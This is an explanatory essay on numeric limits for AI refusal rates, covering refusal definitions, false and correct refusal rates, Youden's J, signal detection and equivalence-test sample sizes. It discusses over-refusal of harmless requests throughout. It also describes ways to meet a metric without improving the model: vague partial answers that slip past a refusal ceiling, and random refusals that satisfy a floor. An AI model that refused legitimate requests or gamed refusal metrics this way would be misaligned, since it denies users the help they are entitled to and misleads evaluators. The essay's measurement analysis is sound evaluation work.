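# Numeric limits on AI refusal rates as a condition for deployment

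## Refusal rates and what a two-sided limit on them means

Developers train large language models to decline some requests, such as writing a threatening letter or explaining how to make a poison. The share of requests that a model declines is its refusal rate. Because models also decline harmless requests by mistake, some developers, benchmark makers and buyers want a numeric limit on this rate before they accept a model for use. The limit can be a ceiling alone. A two-sided limit adds a floor, so the measured rate must fall between the two. Anyone setting either kind of limit must first decide which responses count as refusals and which requests the rate covers.

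### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a response that declines a request on safety or policy grounds, whether it comes from the model or a separate filter. A model may also decline because it lacks the evidence to answer or is leaving the decision to a human official. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026) separates both cases from safety refusals, because a single label would hide why the system declined.

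*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five levels of response, from full help to flat refusal. The table below illustrates them with invented replies to a harmless example question from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

| Response | What the model does | Reply to the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
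| Full compliance | Answers the whole question | Describes bag concealment, swapped price tags and staged distractions, with the signs of each |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague or incomplete help and never says that it is declining | "Theft takes many forms, and attentive staff make a difference." |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers something related | "I can't describe methods, but I can suggest a safer shop layout." |
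| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | "I can't help, because this information could assist thieves." |
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason | "I can't help with that." |

Researchers differ on which replies count as refusals. Zheng and colleagues, who studied how 480 people reacted to such replies, counted everything short of full compliance. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sorts replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. It classes a reply that offers only an alternative as a full refusal, as when a model suggests decorating a piñata instead of smashing it. A reply that objects and then answers anyway is a partial refusal, as when a model warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies a reply by what it provides, regardless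 of whether it says it is refusing or complying, so the airport reply would count as full compliance.

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on whether partial refusals count. Röttger and colleagues put 250 safe questions to Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, using its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text). Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the questions and partially refused another 21.6%, so one evaluator could report a refusal rate of 38% and another 59.6% from the same answers.

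The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. Cui and colleagues searched replies for stock refusal phrases on their largest set of prompts and used GPT-4 as a judge on smaller ones. On samples, the two methods differed by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. They call these gaps minimal, which is fair for models that refuse at least half the prompts, but the larger gap would take up most of a 3% ceiling.

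Partial compliance causes the most trouble because it lets a developer get around a ceiling on refusals. If a test looks only for statements of refusal, a developer can pass it by training the model to answer vaguely, which doesn't help the shopkeeper. Yet some partial answers are the right ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, because of dual-use requests, where the same information serves legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's older model o3 gave a complete technical answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework material, but a one-line refusal when a more suspicious wording asked for the same facts. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and a "safe completion", which gives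 general guidance without the operational detail. Counting a safe completion as either a refusal or full compliance would misdescribe it, so evaluators should report partial compliance as a separate share of responses.

Filters add a smaller complication. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and a safety filter blocked 2% of the requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logs such blocks separately from refusals that the model writes. The user gets no answer either way, so both should count toward a deployed system's refusal rate. Recording them separately still helps the developer, who can retune a filter without retraining the model.

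### Four rates and an index

Suppose a system receives 1,000 requests and, under the operator's written policy, should refuse 50 of them. The outcomes fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Should refuse | Should answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Answered | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The harmful share, p, is the fraction of all requests that the system should refuse (50 out of 1,000, or 5%). The overall refusal rate, r, is the fraction of all requests that it does refuse (59 out of 1,000, or 5.9%). The false refusal rate, f, which many researchers call over-refusal, is the fraction of acceptable requests that it refuses (19 out of 950, or 2%). The correct refusal rate, h, is the fraction of harmful requests that it refuses (40 out of 50, or 80%).

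Of these, r is by far the easiest to measure, since nobody has to decide which requests were acceptable. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a "reject rate", calculated as refused queries divided by all queries. Developers measure the same thing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download). It gives refusal rates for 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, as a stand-in for the traffic the model would meet in use. Beam refused 2.3% of the prompts, and the two comparison models refused 2.7% and 4.3%.

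Measuring f and h requires labelling every request according to a policy. A stricter policy moves requests from the right-hand column of the table to the left, which changes both f and h even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Definitions also vary. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines an over-refusal rate that matches f, but pairs it with a "harmful compliance rate", the share of harmful prompts that draw unsafe content from the model. This is close to 1 − h but not equal to it, because a model that answers a harmful prompt with something innocuous has neither refused nor complied harmfully.

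Youden's J condenses h and f into one figure. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 as a measure of how good a medical test is. As the commentary *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* sets out, J equals sensitivity (the share of sick people whom the test detects) plus specificity (the share of healthy people whom it clears) minus 1. If a harmful request takes the place of a sick patient, sensitivity is h and specificity is 1 − f, so that

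J = h + (1 − f) − 1 = h − f.

The system in the table scores 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. A score of 1 means no errors of either kind. A score of 0 means that refusals carry no information about which requests are harmful. A system can score 0 by refusing everything (h and f both 1), refusing nothing (both 0), or refusing at random. A score below 0 means the system refuses a larger share of acceptable requests than of harmful ones.

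J gives h and f equal weight, but that does not make it neutral between the two errors, as *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) points out for medical tests. In the example, one more harmful request caught raises h by 1/50, and one more false refusal raises f by 1/950. J therefore gives one catch the same weight as 19 false refusals. In general the ratio is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of requests that are harmful, so if only one request in a thousand were harmful it would be 999 to 1. An operator guarding against catastrophic misuse might accept that ratio, but hardly anyone would choose it for mildly rude jokes. J is useful for comparing systems on the same requests, but using it as a condition for deployment sets the ratio without anyone having discussed it.

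### Acceptance criteria, bands and intervals

An acceptance criterion, an idea from ordinary engineering, is a condition, fixed before testing, that a system must meet before a customer or other authorised body will accept it. *SWE-034*, a page of NASA's software handbook, tells project managers to agree the criteria with the customer at the start, including an acceptable range for each. The software passes if its test results match expectations or fall within the agreed range. Otherwise, the customer may reject it or accept it on conditions both sides settled beforehand. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Developers must test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, but the article does not specify which metrics or numbers to use.

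A tolerance band is a policy choice, so collecting more data does not change it. For example, a hospital might decide to accept a model whose overall refusal rate on the hospital's own requests is between 2% and 5%. This kind of band is easy to confuse with two statistical ranges, partly because their names are similar.

The hospital then tries 500 requests and the model refuses 20, a rate of 4%. Another 500 requests would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and here it runs from roughly 2.6% to 6.1%. The method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The measured rate is inside the band, but part of the interval is outside, so the hospital cannot yet be confident that the true rate is within its limits. Testing more requests would narrow the interval.

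A statistical tolerance interval describes the spread of individual cases. If the supplier measured r at 60 hospitals, it might calculate with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all similar hospitals would see a rate between 1% and 9%. More data would make those endpoints more accurate, but they would not converge on a single value, because hospitals differ. A supplier could meet a band of 2% to 5% on average, with a tight confidence interval around that average, and still have many customers outside the band.

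### Limits on r, on f and on h

"A band on refusals" may refer to any of the three rates, and a developer who accepts one makes a different promise in each case. With a limit on r, the developer promises that the model will refuse a certain share of requests, given a certain mix of users. With a ceiling on f, the developer promises people with acceptable requests that the model will seldom refuse them. A floor on h is meant to protect people whom a harmful answer might injure.

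Suppose a second system receives the same 1,000 requests and refuses 10 of the 50 harmful ones and 49 of the 950 acceptable ones. Its overall refusal rate is also 5.9%, so for any band on r, either both systems pass or both fail. But h is 20% instead of 80%, f is about 5.2% instead of 2%, and J is 0.15 instead of 0.78. How tightly a limit on r constrains h and f depends on p.

Only the overall refusal rate, r, has a natural use for both an upper and a lower limit. The false refusal rate, f, needs only a ceiling, and h, the rate at which the system refuses requests it should refuse, needs only a floor. A two-sided limit can therefore be either a band on r or a ceiling on f together with a floor on h. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* favours something like the second option, with a hard limit on severely harmful help and a separate tolerance for false refusals.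 That option is the better commitment, but it takes more work to check because it needs labelled requests.

The reason for a floor is that a model that refuses nothing passes every ceiling. Röttger and colleagues found that Mistral-7B, a small open model, came close to this when run without a safety prompt. It fully refused only 0.8% of their safe questions, so it would have passed a 1% ceiling on f, but it also complied with even the most unsafe questions. The same reasoning applies to r wherever some of the traffic is harmful. *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that refusal rates of zero are not expected on WildChat, because some harmful prompts may remain after filtering. A floor on r can also serve as an alarm, since a sudden drop in refusals may mean that a filter has stopped working, but it cannot show that the model is refusing the right requests.

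### How researchers came to measure false refusals

Early safety tests counted only harmful answers, so a model that refused every prompt would have looked perfectly harmless while being useless. Röttger and colleagues describe one widely used set of 100,000 sentence openings, for which testers recorded how often a model added toxic text. XSTest, released in 2023, also tested whether models refuse safe prompts. It has 250 safe questions worded like unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits, such as changing the Python process to a person. By 2024, XSTest was already too easy for the best models. OR-Bench, released that year, has 80,000 safe prompts. Cui and colleagues made them by having one language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and keeping those that a majority of three other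 models judged safe. They also included a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts, and added 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

Both are now outdated as measures of the strongest systems. Jordan tested models in August 2026 and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, with few false refusals left to count. Newer tests keep the two-sided design. *FalseReject* (2025) scores benign and toxic prompts separately, and *BioTIER* (2026) has one set of biology prompts that models should refuse and another that they should permit. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, launched an index on 1 December 2026 that combines four public tests with a new one on whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. These sets are not interchangeable. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared its own freshly generated over-refusal test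 with older ones and found that its scores agreed fairly well with OR-Bench's but not with XSTest's. An acceptance criterion that limits f therefore has to specify the prompts as well as the percentage.

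## What a limit on the refusal rate implies about who is refused

The overall refusal rate, r, is tempting to limit because it is the easiest to measure. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how much we can infer from such a limit about the false refusal rate, f, and the correct refusal rate, h.

### One total, two unknown rates

Harmful requests, a share p of the traffic, add p·h to the overall rate, and acceptable requests add (1 − p)·f. Together,

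r = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026). The people who test positive include some who have the condition and some who don't.

Suppose system A receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful (p = 2%). It refuses 190 of the harmful requests (h = 95%) and 294 of the 9,800 acceptable ones (f = 3%), for a total of 484 refusals (r = 4.84%). System B receives the same requests and also refuses 484, but only 20 of those are harmful (h = 10%) and 464 are acceptable (f = 4.735%). Youden's J (h − f) is 0.92 for A and 0.05 for B. Real models can also refuse often while barely distinguishing harmful requests from acceptable ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built from biology research prompts, Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of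 any model and a J near zero.

Most of the people either system refuses had made an acceptable request. The share of refusals that are correct is p·h/r, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the positive predictive value. It is 39% for A and 4% for B. A judges harmful requests well, but its figure is low because they are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a fraud defence that disturbs only one legitimate interaction in 1,000. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4% of the defence's interventions are correct.

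Now suppose an auditor knows only that r is 4.84% and p is 2%. Solving the equation for f gives

f = (r − p·h) / (1 − p).

If the system refuses every harmful request, f is 2.84/98, or about 2.9%. If it refuses none of them, f is 4.84/98, or about 4.9%. So f lies between those two values, while h can be anything from 0 to 1. Social scientists call this the method of bounds. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, credit it to Duncan and Davis (1953) and note that the bounds are often too wide to be useful. When harmful requests are rare, r measures little except false refusals. Here, all 200 harmful requests together can change r by only two percentage points, so the bounds are narrow for f but useless for h.

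Developers already read r this way. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people extracting dangerous information from its Claude models. The filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and Anthropic treats this increase as over-refusal of harmless queries. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), refused 0.05% of real traffic. Because r is a weighted average of h and f, f cannot exceed r in any system that refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on f. However, h cannot be inferred from it, and the team investigated h separately by having people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the filters.

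### The same model with different users

The equation can also be written as r = f + p·J, so each extra percentage point of harmful requests raises r by J points, which is 0.92 for system A and 0.05 for B. The table shows how r changes when users send a different share of harmful requests to the same two systems. It includes a perfect system, with h = 1 and f = 0, for comparison. The last column gives the range of r that is possible when h is at least 90% and f is at most 4%.

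| Harmful share, p | System A | System B | Perfect system | Range of r if h ≥ 90% and f ≤ 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% to 4.2% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2% | 1.8% to 5.9% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 5.8% | 20% | 18% to 23.2% |

A fails a fixed band of 4% to 6% in the first and last rows, and meets it only while p is between about 1.1% and 3.3%. The perfect system fails in every row. B passes in every row because it refuses at nearly the same rate whoever is asking. The 6% ceiling is also dangerous in the last row, because a system can meet it only by answering at least 70% of the harmful requests.

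A band that moves with p avoids some of this. If the operator wants h to be at least h₀ and f at most f₀, then r must lie between p·h₀ and p + (1 − p)·f₀, the range shown in the last column. System A falls inside this range in all three rows. B falls outside it in the first row, where its f is too high, and far outside it in the last, where its h is too low. A rate outside the range proves that the system breaks one of the two requirements, but a system that breaks them can still fall inside it, as B does in the middle row.

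All of this assumes that the operator knows p. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, rates 3% to 4% of conversations on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok as toxic. These figures are the closest thing to a public estimate of p, but they are only a rough guide because toxic language is not the same as a harmful request. If they did equal p, system A would refuse about 6% of requests on Perplexity and 14% on Grok. Across all the platforms, different detection methods found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations. That uncertainty alone would move A's expected r from 9.3% to 11.9%, more than the width of a two-point band.

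The mix of requests can also change over time. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) analysed logs of real conversations and found that, in the largest samples, the overall refusal rate tripled during the collection period. Each of those samples came from a single version of a model, so a change in the requests is a more likely cause than a change in the model.

If p could be anything from 0.2% to 20%, the moving band has to stretch from 0.2% to 23.2%, and almost any system passes. An operator who already knows h and f from labelled tests can instead work backwards to p, using

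p = (r − f) / (h − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct disease surveys. It fails when h equals f, because the refusals then carry no information about p. It can also be very imprecise when p is small. Edwards and colleagues apply it to data on 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive on a rapid HIV test with error rates close to system A's. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error was that large mostly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

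One can also use h and f to recalculate every site's refusal rate for a common value of p, as Al Hasan and Biswas do when they compare refusals of prompts about different demographic groups. System A would then score 4.84% at every site. But an operator who has h and f can simply limit those instead of r.

Estimating h and f from many sites with known p, without labelling any refusals, can give wrong answers. The method is to plot r against p, fit a straight line, and read off f where p is 0 and h where p is 1. Political scientists use it to estimate how groups voted from district totals, and *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) shows how it can fail. In North Carolina in 1968, the segregationist George Wallace did best in counties with larger Black populations. Yet in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states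 reported voting for him. White voters in the North Carolina counties with larger Black populations supported him more than white voters elsewhere did.

Refusal rates could mislead in the same way if sites with more harmful requests also have acceptable requests that look more suspicious, as a security firm might. Suppose the model refuses 60% of harmful requests (h) at each of two sites. At the first, 1% of requests are harmful (p) and the model refuses 2% of acceptable ones (f). At the second, p is 10% and f is 5%. The overall refusal rates are then 2.6% and 10.5%, and extending a line through them to p = 100% gives an estimate for h of about 90%, well above the true 60%.

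### Uneven refusals among acceptable requests

Limiting f directly removes the dependence on p, but f is also an average. Suppose that everybody sends the same number of acceptable requests, and a system refuses 5% of users 41% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time. Then

f = 0.05 × 41% + 0.95 × 1% = 3%,

exactly as for system A. The unlucky 5% might be nurses asking about overdoses, and they would receive about two thirds of all the false refusals. In general, a group that sends a share g of the acceptable requests can have a false refusal rate as high as f/g. With f at 3%, that is 60% for a group sending 5% of the requests. For a group sending 3%, it is 100%, so the system could refuse everything they ask and still meet a 3% ceiling.

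Separate limits for each task domain help when a group's requests fall mostly within one domain. A limit on f for clinical questions would expose the nurses' problem. It would not help people who write in a minority dialect, because their requests are spread over every domain. Splitting the test by domain also leaves fewer prompts in each part, which increases sampling error. Experiments that change who is asking can measure how unevenly real systems treat their users.

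### Refusing at random

Where only 0.2% of requests are harmful, system A's refusal rate of 3.2% is below the 4% floor. Its developer could meet the floor, without improving the system, by refusing a random 0.84% of the requests that A would otherwise answer. Out of 10,000 requests, that adds about 82 refusals. A already refuses 19 of the 20 harmful requests, and there is less than a 1% chance that the extra refusals include the one it misses. The overall rate rises to 4%, f rises from 3% to 3.8%, and h stays at 95%.

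More generally, if a developer refuses a random fraction q of the remaining requests, h becomes h + q(1 − h) and f becomes f + q(1 − f). Their difference, J, shrinks to (1 − q)·J, so the system enters the band slightly worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse.

Chatbots already refuse partly by chance, because most of them choose each word with some randomness. Kireyev's largest samples contain hundreds of pairs of near-identical prompts where the same model refused one and answered the other. Vicuna-13B, for example, refused one user who wanted a gangster's speech made "a little more violent" and answered another who sent exactly the same words.

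Kireyev used this randomness to compare what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer to a similar prompt, looking only at prompts with at least a slight sign of risk. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other 6 showed no clear effect. Adding random refusals to meet a minimum refusal rate would risk driving users away and protect almost nobody.

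### Stricter or more discerning

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make perceptual judgements, separates two reasons why a refusal rate might rise. Imagine that a system gives each request a score for how harmful it looks and refuses every request above some threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The separation, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means a stricter system. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when AI models should act, gives the standard formulas for bell curves of equal spread. With h as the hit rate and f as the false-alarm rate,

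d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)].

Here z(x) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion x of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The table applies the formulas to the running example, with p at 2%, and adds two altered versions of system A.

| System | h | f | r | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 3% | 4.8% | 3.53 | 0.12 |
| A, made stricter | 98.8% | 10% | 11.8% | 3.53 | −0.48 |
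| A, made more discerning | 99% | 1% | 3.0% | 4.65 | 0.00 |
| B | 10% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 0.39 | 1.48 |

Compared with A, the stricter version refuses seven or eight more harmful requests per 10,000 requests, and 686 more acceptable ones. The more discerning version refuses eight more harmful requests and 196 fewer acceptable ones. It is the best system in the table, but it would fail a 4% floor because its overall refusal rate is 3%.

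A model can refuse more harmful requests than another model and still be worse at telling them from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of open models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound risky. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-9B refused 99.2% of the harmful requests and 87.4% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of 1.25. Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of 2.42.

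A developer can change c by editing the system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that told the model to prioritise refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 under prompts that told it to answer where possible, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. The prompts affected d′ less, and the direction of the effect varied between models. More explicit instructions, with a default for doubtful cases, lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and left d′ almost unchanged.

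Take a model whose d′, its ability to tell requests it should refuse from those it should answer, is 2.4, about the average in that study. Lowering c, its threshold for refusing, from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the share of requests it correctly refuses from 74% to 82% and the share it wrongly refuses from 4% to 6.7%. If 2% of all requests should be refused, its overall refusal rate rises from 5.4% to 8.2%. A supplier can therefore move a model into or out of a refusal-rate band by rewording a paragraph of instructions.

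The model matters far more for d′, which ranged from 0.98 for an open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88. These three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their ranking is unreliable.

Users can also move the threshold without changing what they ask. Zhang and colleagues attached a blank white image to each request and found that the threshold clearly shifted in 17 of 22 model set-ups, becoming stricter in 10 and more lenient in 7. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, the refusal rate fell from 61.8% to 29.3% for harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% for harmless ones, while d′ stayed the same. So r can change when users start attaching pictures, even if p does not.

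If an operator tells a model how common harmful requests are, the model may not adjust its refusal threshold by the right amount. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested a similar idea on judgements about texts by giving models the base rate of one class. Models without instruction training shifted their thresholds too little, and some instruction-trained models shifted theirs too much.

The two formulas also assume that both groups of scores have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) checked this for factual questions and found slopes of 0.52 to 0.84, where equal spread would give 1. If refusals behave similarly, a d′ measured at one threshold will not exactly predict h and f at another. An evaluator with access to the scores can avoid the assumption by trying several thresholds and recording both rates at each.

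### The argument over floors

A maximum for f, the share of safe requests refused, needs to be paired with a minimum for h, the share of harmful requests refused. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared safety filters after setting each one to flag at most 5% of safe requests. The Iris filter and a DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, at 88.8% and 88.5%. But at the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. If both flagged the full 5% of safe requests and 2% of all requests were harmful, the overall refusal rate r would be 6.5% for Iris and 5.8% for DeepSeek. Requiring r to be between 4% and 6% would therefore reject the better filter and accept the worse one, while requiring h to be at least 75% would accept Iris and reject DeepSeek.

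A floor on r is easy to monitor and, combined with other information, can guarantee a minimum value of h. Suppose labelled tests show that f is at most 3% and p is 2%, and the contract requires r to be at least 4.5%. Refusals of acceptable requests can contribute at most 2.94 percentage points to r, so refusals of harmful requests must contribute at least 1.56 of a possible 2, which means h is at least 78%. But this minimum depends heavily on p, and drops to 53% if p is really 3%. The more discerning version of system A would also fail the requirement, because its r is only 3%. And an operator who can label enough requests to measure f can measure h directly, by sending the system prompts that it ought to refuse.

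Nobody wants false refusals for their own sake. The argument for a floor on f is that, at a fixed d′, a system can avoid nearly all false refusals only by letting harmful requests through. With a d′ of 2.4, an f of 0.1% implies that h is only about 25%, so an auditor who finds almost no false refusals has reason to suspect a lax threshold.

That suspicion is a good reason to check h but not to require false refusals, because d′ varies between models. Al Hasan and Biswas found essentially no correlation (−0.03) between false refusals and harmful compliance across 21 models. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of the benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. A floor on f would have favoured Airavata, and a developer could meet it by making a model refuse at random.

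A two-sided limit is most plausible for requests on which experts disagree, which belong to neither column of the harmful-or-acceptable table. If these requests make up 3% of traffic, refusing all of them rather than none raises r by three percentage points, which is more than the width of a 4% to 6% band. Suppose that, on average, 40% of qualified reviewers would refuse such a request. A model that refuses all or none of them does not reflect professional opinion, and a band of perhaps 25% to 55% on the refusal rate for these requests would detect either extreme.

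But a model could also fall within that band by refusing the right share of requests at random, and two people with the same problem could then get opposite treatment. Disagreement among reviewers does not mean that a model should refuse each request 40% of the time. Often the reviewers would agree on a response that is neither a refusal nor full compliance. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) discusses people who tell a chatbot that they are thinking of suicide. They are usually expressing distress rather than asking for help to harm themselves, and suicide-prevention practice favours staying in contact and planning for safety together. A good reply withholds information about methods and continues the conversation. For requests like these, an operator would do better to specify what the reply must include and leave out, and test for that, than to set a quota of refusals.

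## How many test prompts it takes to show a rate is within limits

A measured refusal rate within the limits does not prove that the true rate is within them, especially after a small test. Suppose a hospital sets limits of 2% and 4% on the refusal rate for clinical questions, and the supplier's model refuses three of 100 prompts typical of the hospital's traffic. A model with a true rate of 6% would also measure within the limits, by refusing two, three or four of the prompts, about a quarter of the time. A larger test makes this error less likely, but it doesn't help when the true rate is at one of the limits. A model whose true rate is exactly 4% measures within the limits about half the time, however many prompts it gets.

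### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable here because it treats the rate as acceptable unless the data show otherwise, so a supplier could pass by testing very few prompts. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often mistakenly conclude that an effect is absent because a test failed to detect it.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof and assumes that the rate is outside the limits until the data show otherwise. The usual version is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains the logic with the example of a treatment that might change the level of a protein. For the hospital it works like this:

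1. Fix the limits before testing, here 2% and 4%.
2. Suppose the true rate is 4%, and calculate the chance of seeing as few refusals as the test found, or fewer. If the chance is below 5%, conclude that the true rate is under 4%.
3. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and calculate the chance of seeing as many refusals as the test found, or more. If the chance is below 5%, conclude that the true rate is over 2%.
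4. Accept the model only if it passes both tests.

A tester can get practically the same answer by drawing a 90% confidence interval around the measured rate and checking that all of it lies inside the band. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because that leaves 5% outside at each end. Running two tests doesn't double the risk of a wrong acceptance, because the true rate cannot be both too low and too high.

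The supplier also wants a good model to pass. The chance that it does is the test's power. zarathucorp's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, gives a formula for the number of independent prompts needed. With t for the true rate, m for the middle of the band and w for half its width,

n = t(1 − t) × [(a + b) / (w − |t − m|)]².

Here a is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and b is 1.645 for 90% power. For a true rate of 3% and a band of 2% to 4%, n is 0.0291 × (3.29 / 0.01)², or about 3,150 prompts. The table shows how a test of that size performs. It uses an exact binomial version of the two tests, which is available in the statistics package SAS.

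| True rate | Chance that the measured rate is in the band | Chance of passing the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 97% | 59% |
| 3% | over 99% | 88% |
| 3.5% | 94% | 40% |
| 4% | 52% | 4% |
| 4.5% | 9% | under 1% |

To pass, the model must refuse between 77 and 107 of the 3,150 prompts, which is 2.4% to 3.4%. A supplier whose model has a true refusal rate of 3.5% meets the contract but will probably fail this test. By the formula, that supplier needs about 14,600 prompts, because the true rate is only half a percentage point from the limit. A narrower band also requires more prompts. For a model in the middle of the band, a band of 2.5% to 3.5% requires about 12,600 prompts, while a band of 1% to 5% requires fewer than 800.

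*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compared AI maths tutors under six conditions, with 530 cases in each. In one comparison the success rates differed by only 2.1 percentage points, but the 90% interval ran from −2.0 to +6.2, so the test did not establish equivalence within a margin of 5 points. Only 3 of the 15 pairs passed at that margin, while all 15 passed at 10 points. Anyone who chose the margin after seeing the data could therefore have picked one that gave the result they wanted.

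Developers rarely choose a margin beforehand. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh also tabulates the sample sizes such claims would need, but they are too small to give the stated 80% power. The formula accounts for failure at only one end of the margin, but when the true difference is zero a model can fail at either end, so the actual power is about 60%. The same error in the hospital's case would give about 2,490 prompts instead of 3,150.

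In Singh's 1,707 comparisons of models before and after compression, accuracy was identical in 145, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Similarly, when one version of a model replaces another, both could refuse 3% of requests but refuse different people. Sending both versions the same prompts and counting the disagreements would reveal this, and it also takes fewer prompts. If the versions disagree on 2% of prompts and the permitted change in the refusal rate is one percentage point either way, about 2,200 shared prompts are enough, whereas separate samples would need about 6,300 each.

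### A ceiling or a floor alone

A ceiling on the false refusal rate, f, needs only one of the two tests. The simplest plan allows no refusals. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent prompts would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If a model refuses none of 299 acceptable prompts, the tester can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that f is below 1%. Showing that f is below 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts without a refusal. In general, the 95% upper limit after n prompts without a refusal is about 3/n.

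Allowing no refusals keeps the test short, but it can fail a model that is well within the limit. A model with a true refusal rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 prompts without a refusal only 22% of the time. Allowing one refusal raises the number of prompts to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The supplier should choose how many refusals to allow before testing, because adding prompts only after a failed test makes a model that exceeds the limit more likely to pass.

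The older benchmarks are too small to show that a refusal rate is very low. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so even a run with no refusals shows only that f is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. No XSTest result could therefore satisfy a buyer who wants the same confidence that f is below 1%. When Jordan ran it in August 2026, Gemini 3 Flash refused one prompt, a measured rate of 0.4%, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

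The same calculation works for a floor on the correct refusal rate, h, except that the evaluator counts answers instead of refusals. If a model refuses 59 out of 59 harmful prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that h is above 95%. These prompts have to come from a separate set, because ordinary traffic contains too few of them. If 2% of the hospital's 3,150 prompts were harmful, there would be about 63 harmful prompts. If the model refused 60 of those, h could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 98%.

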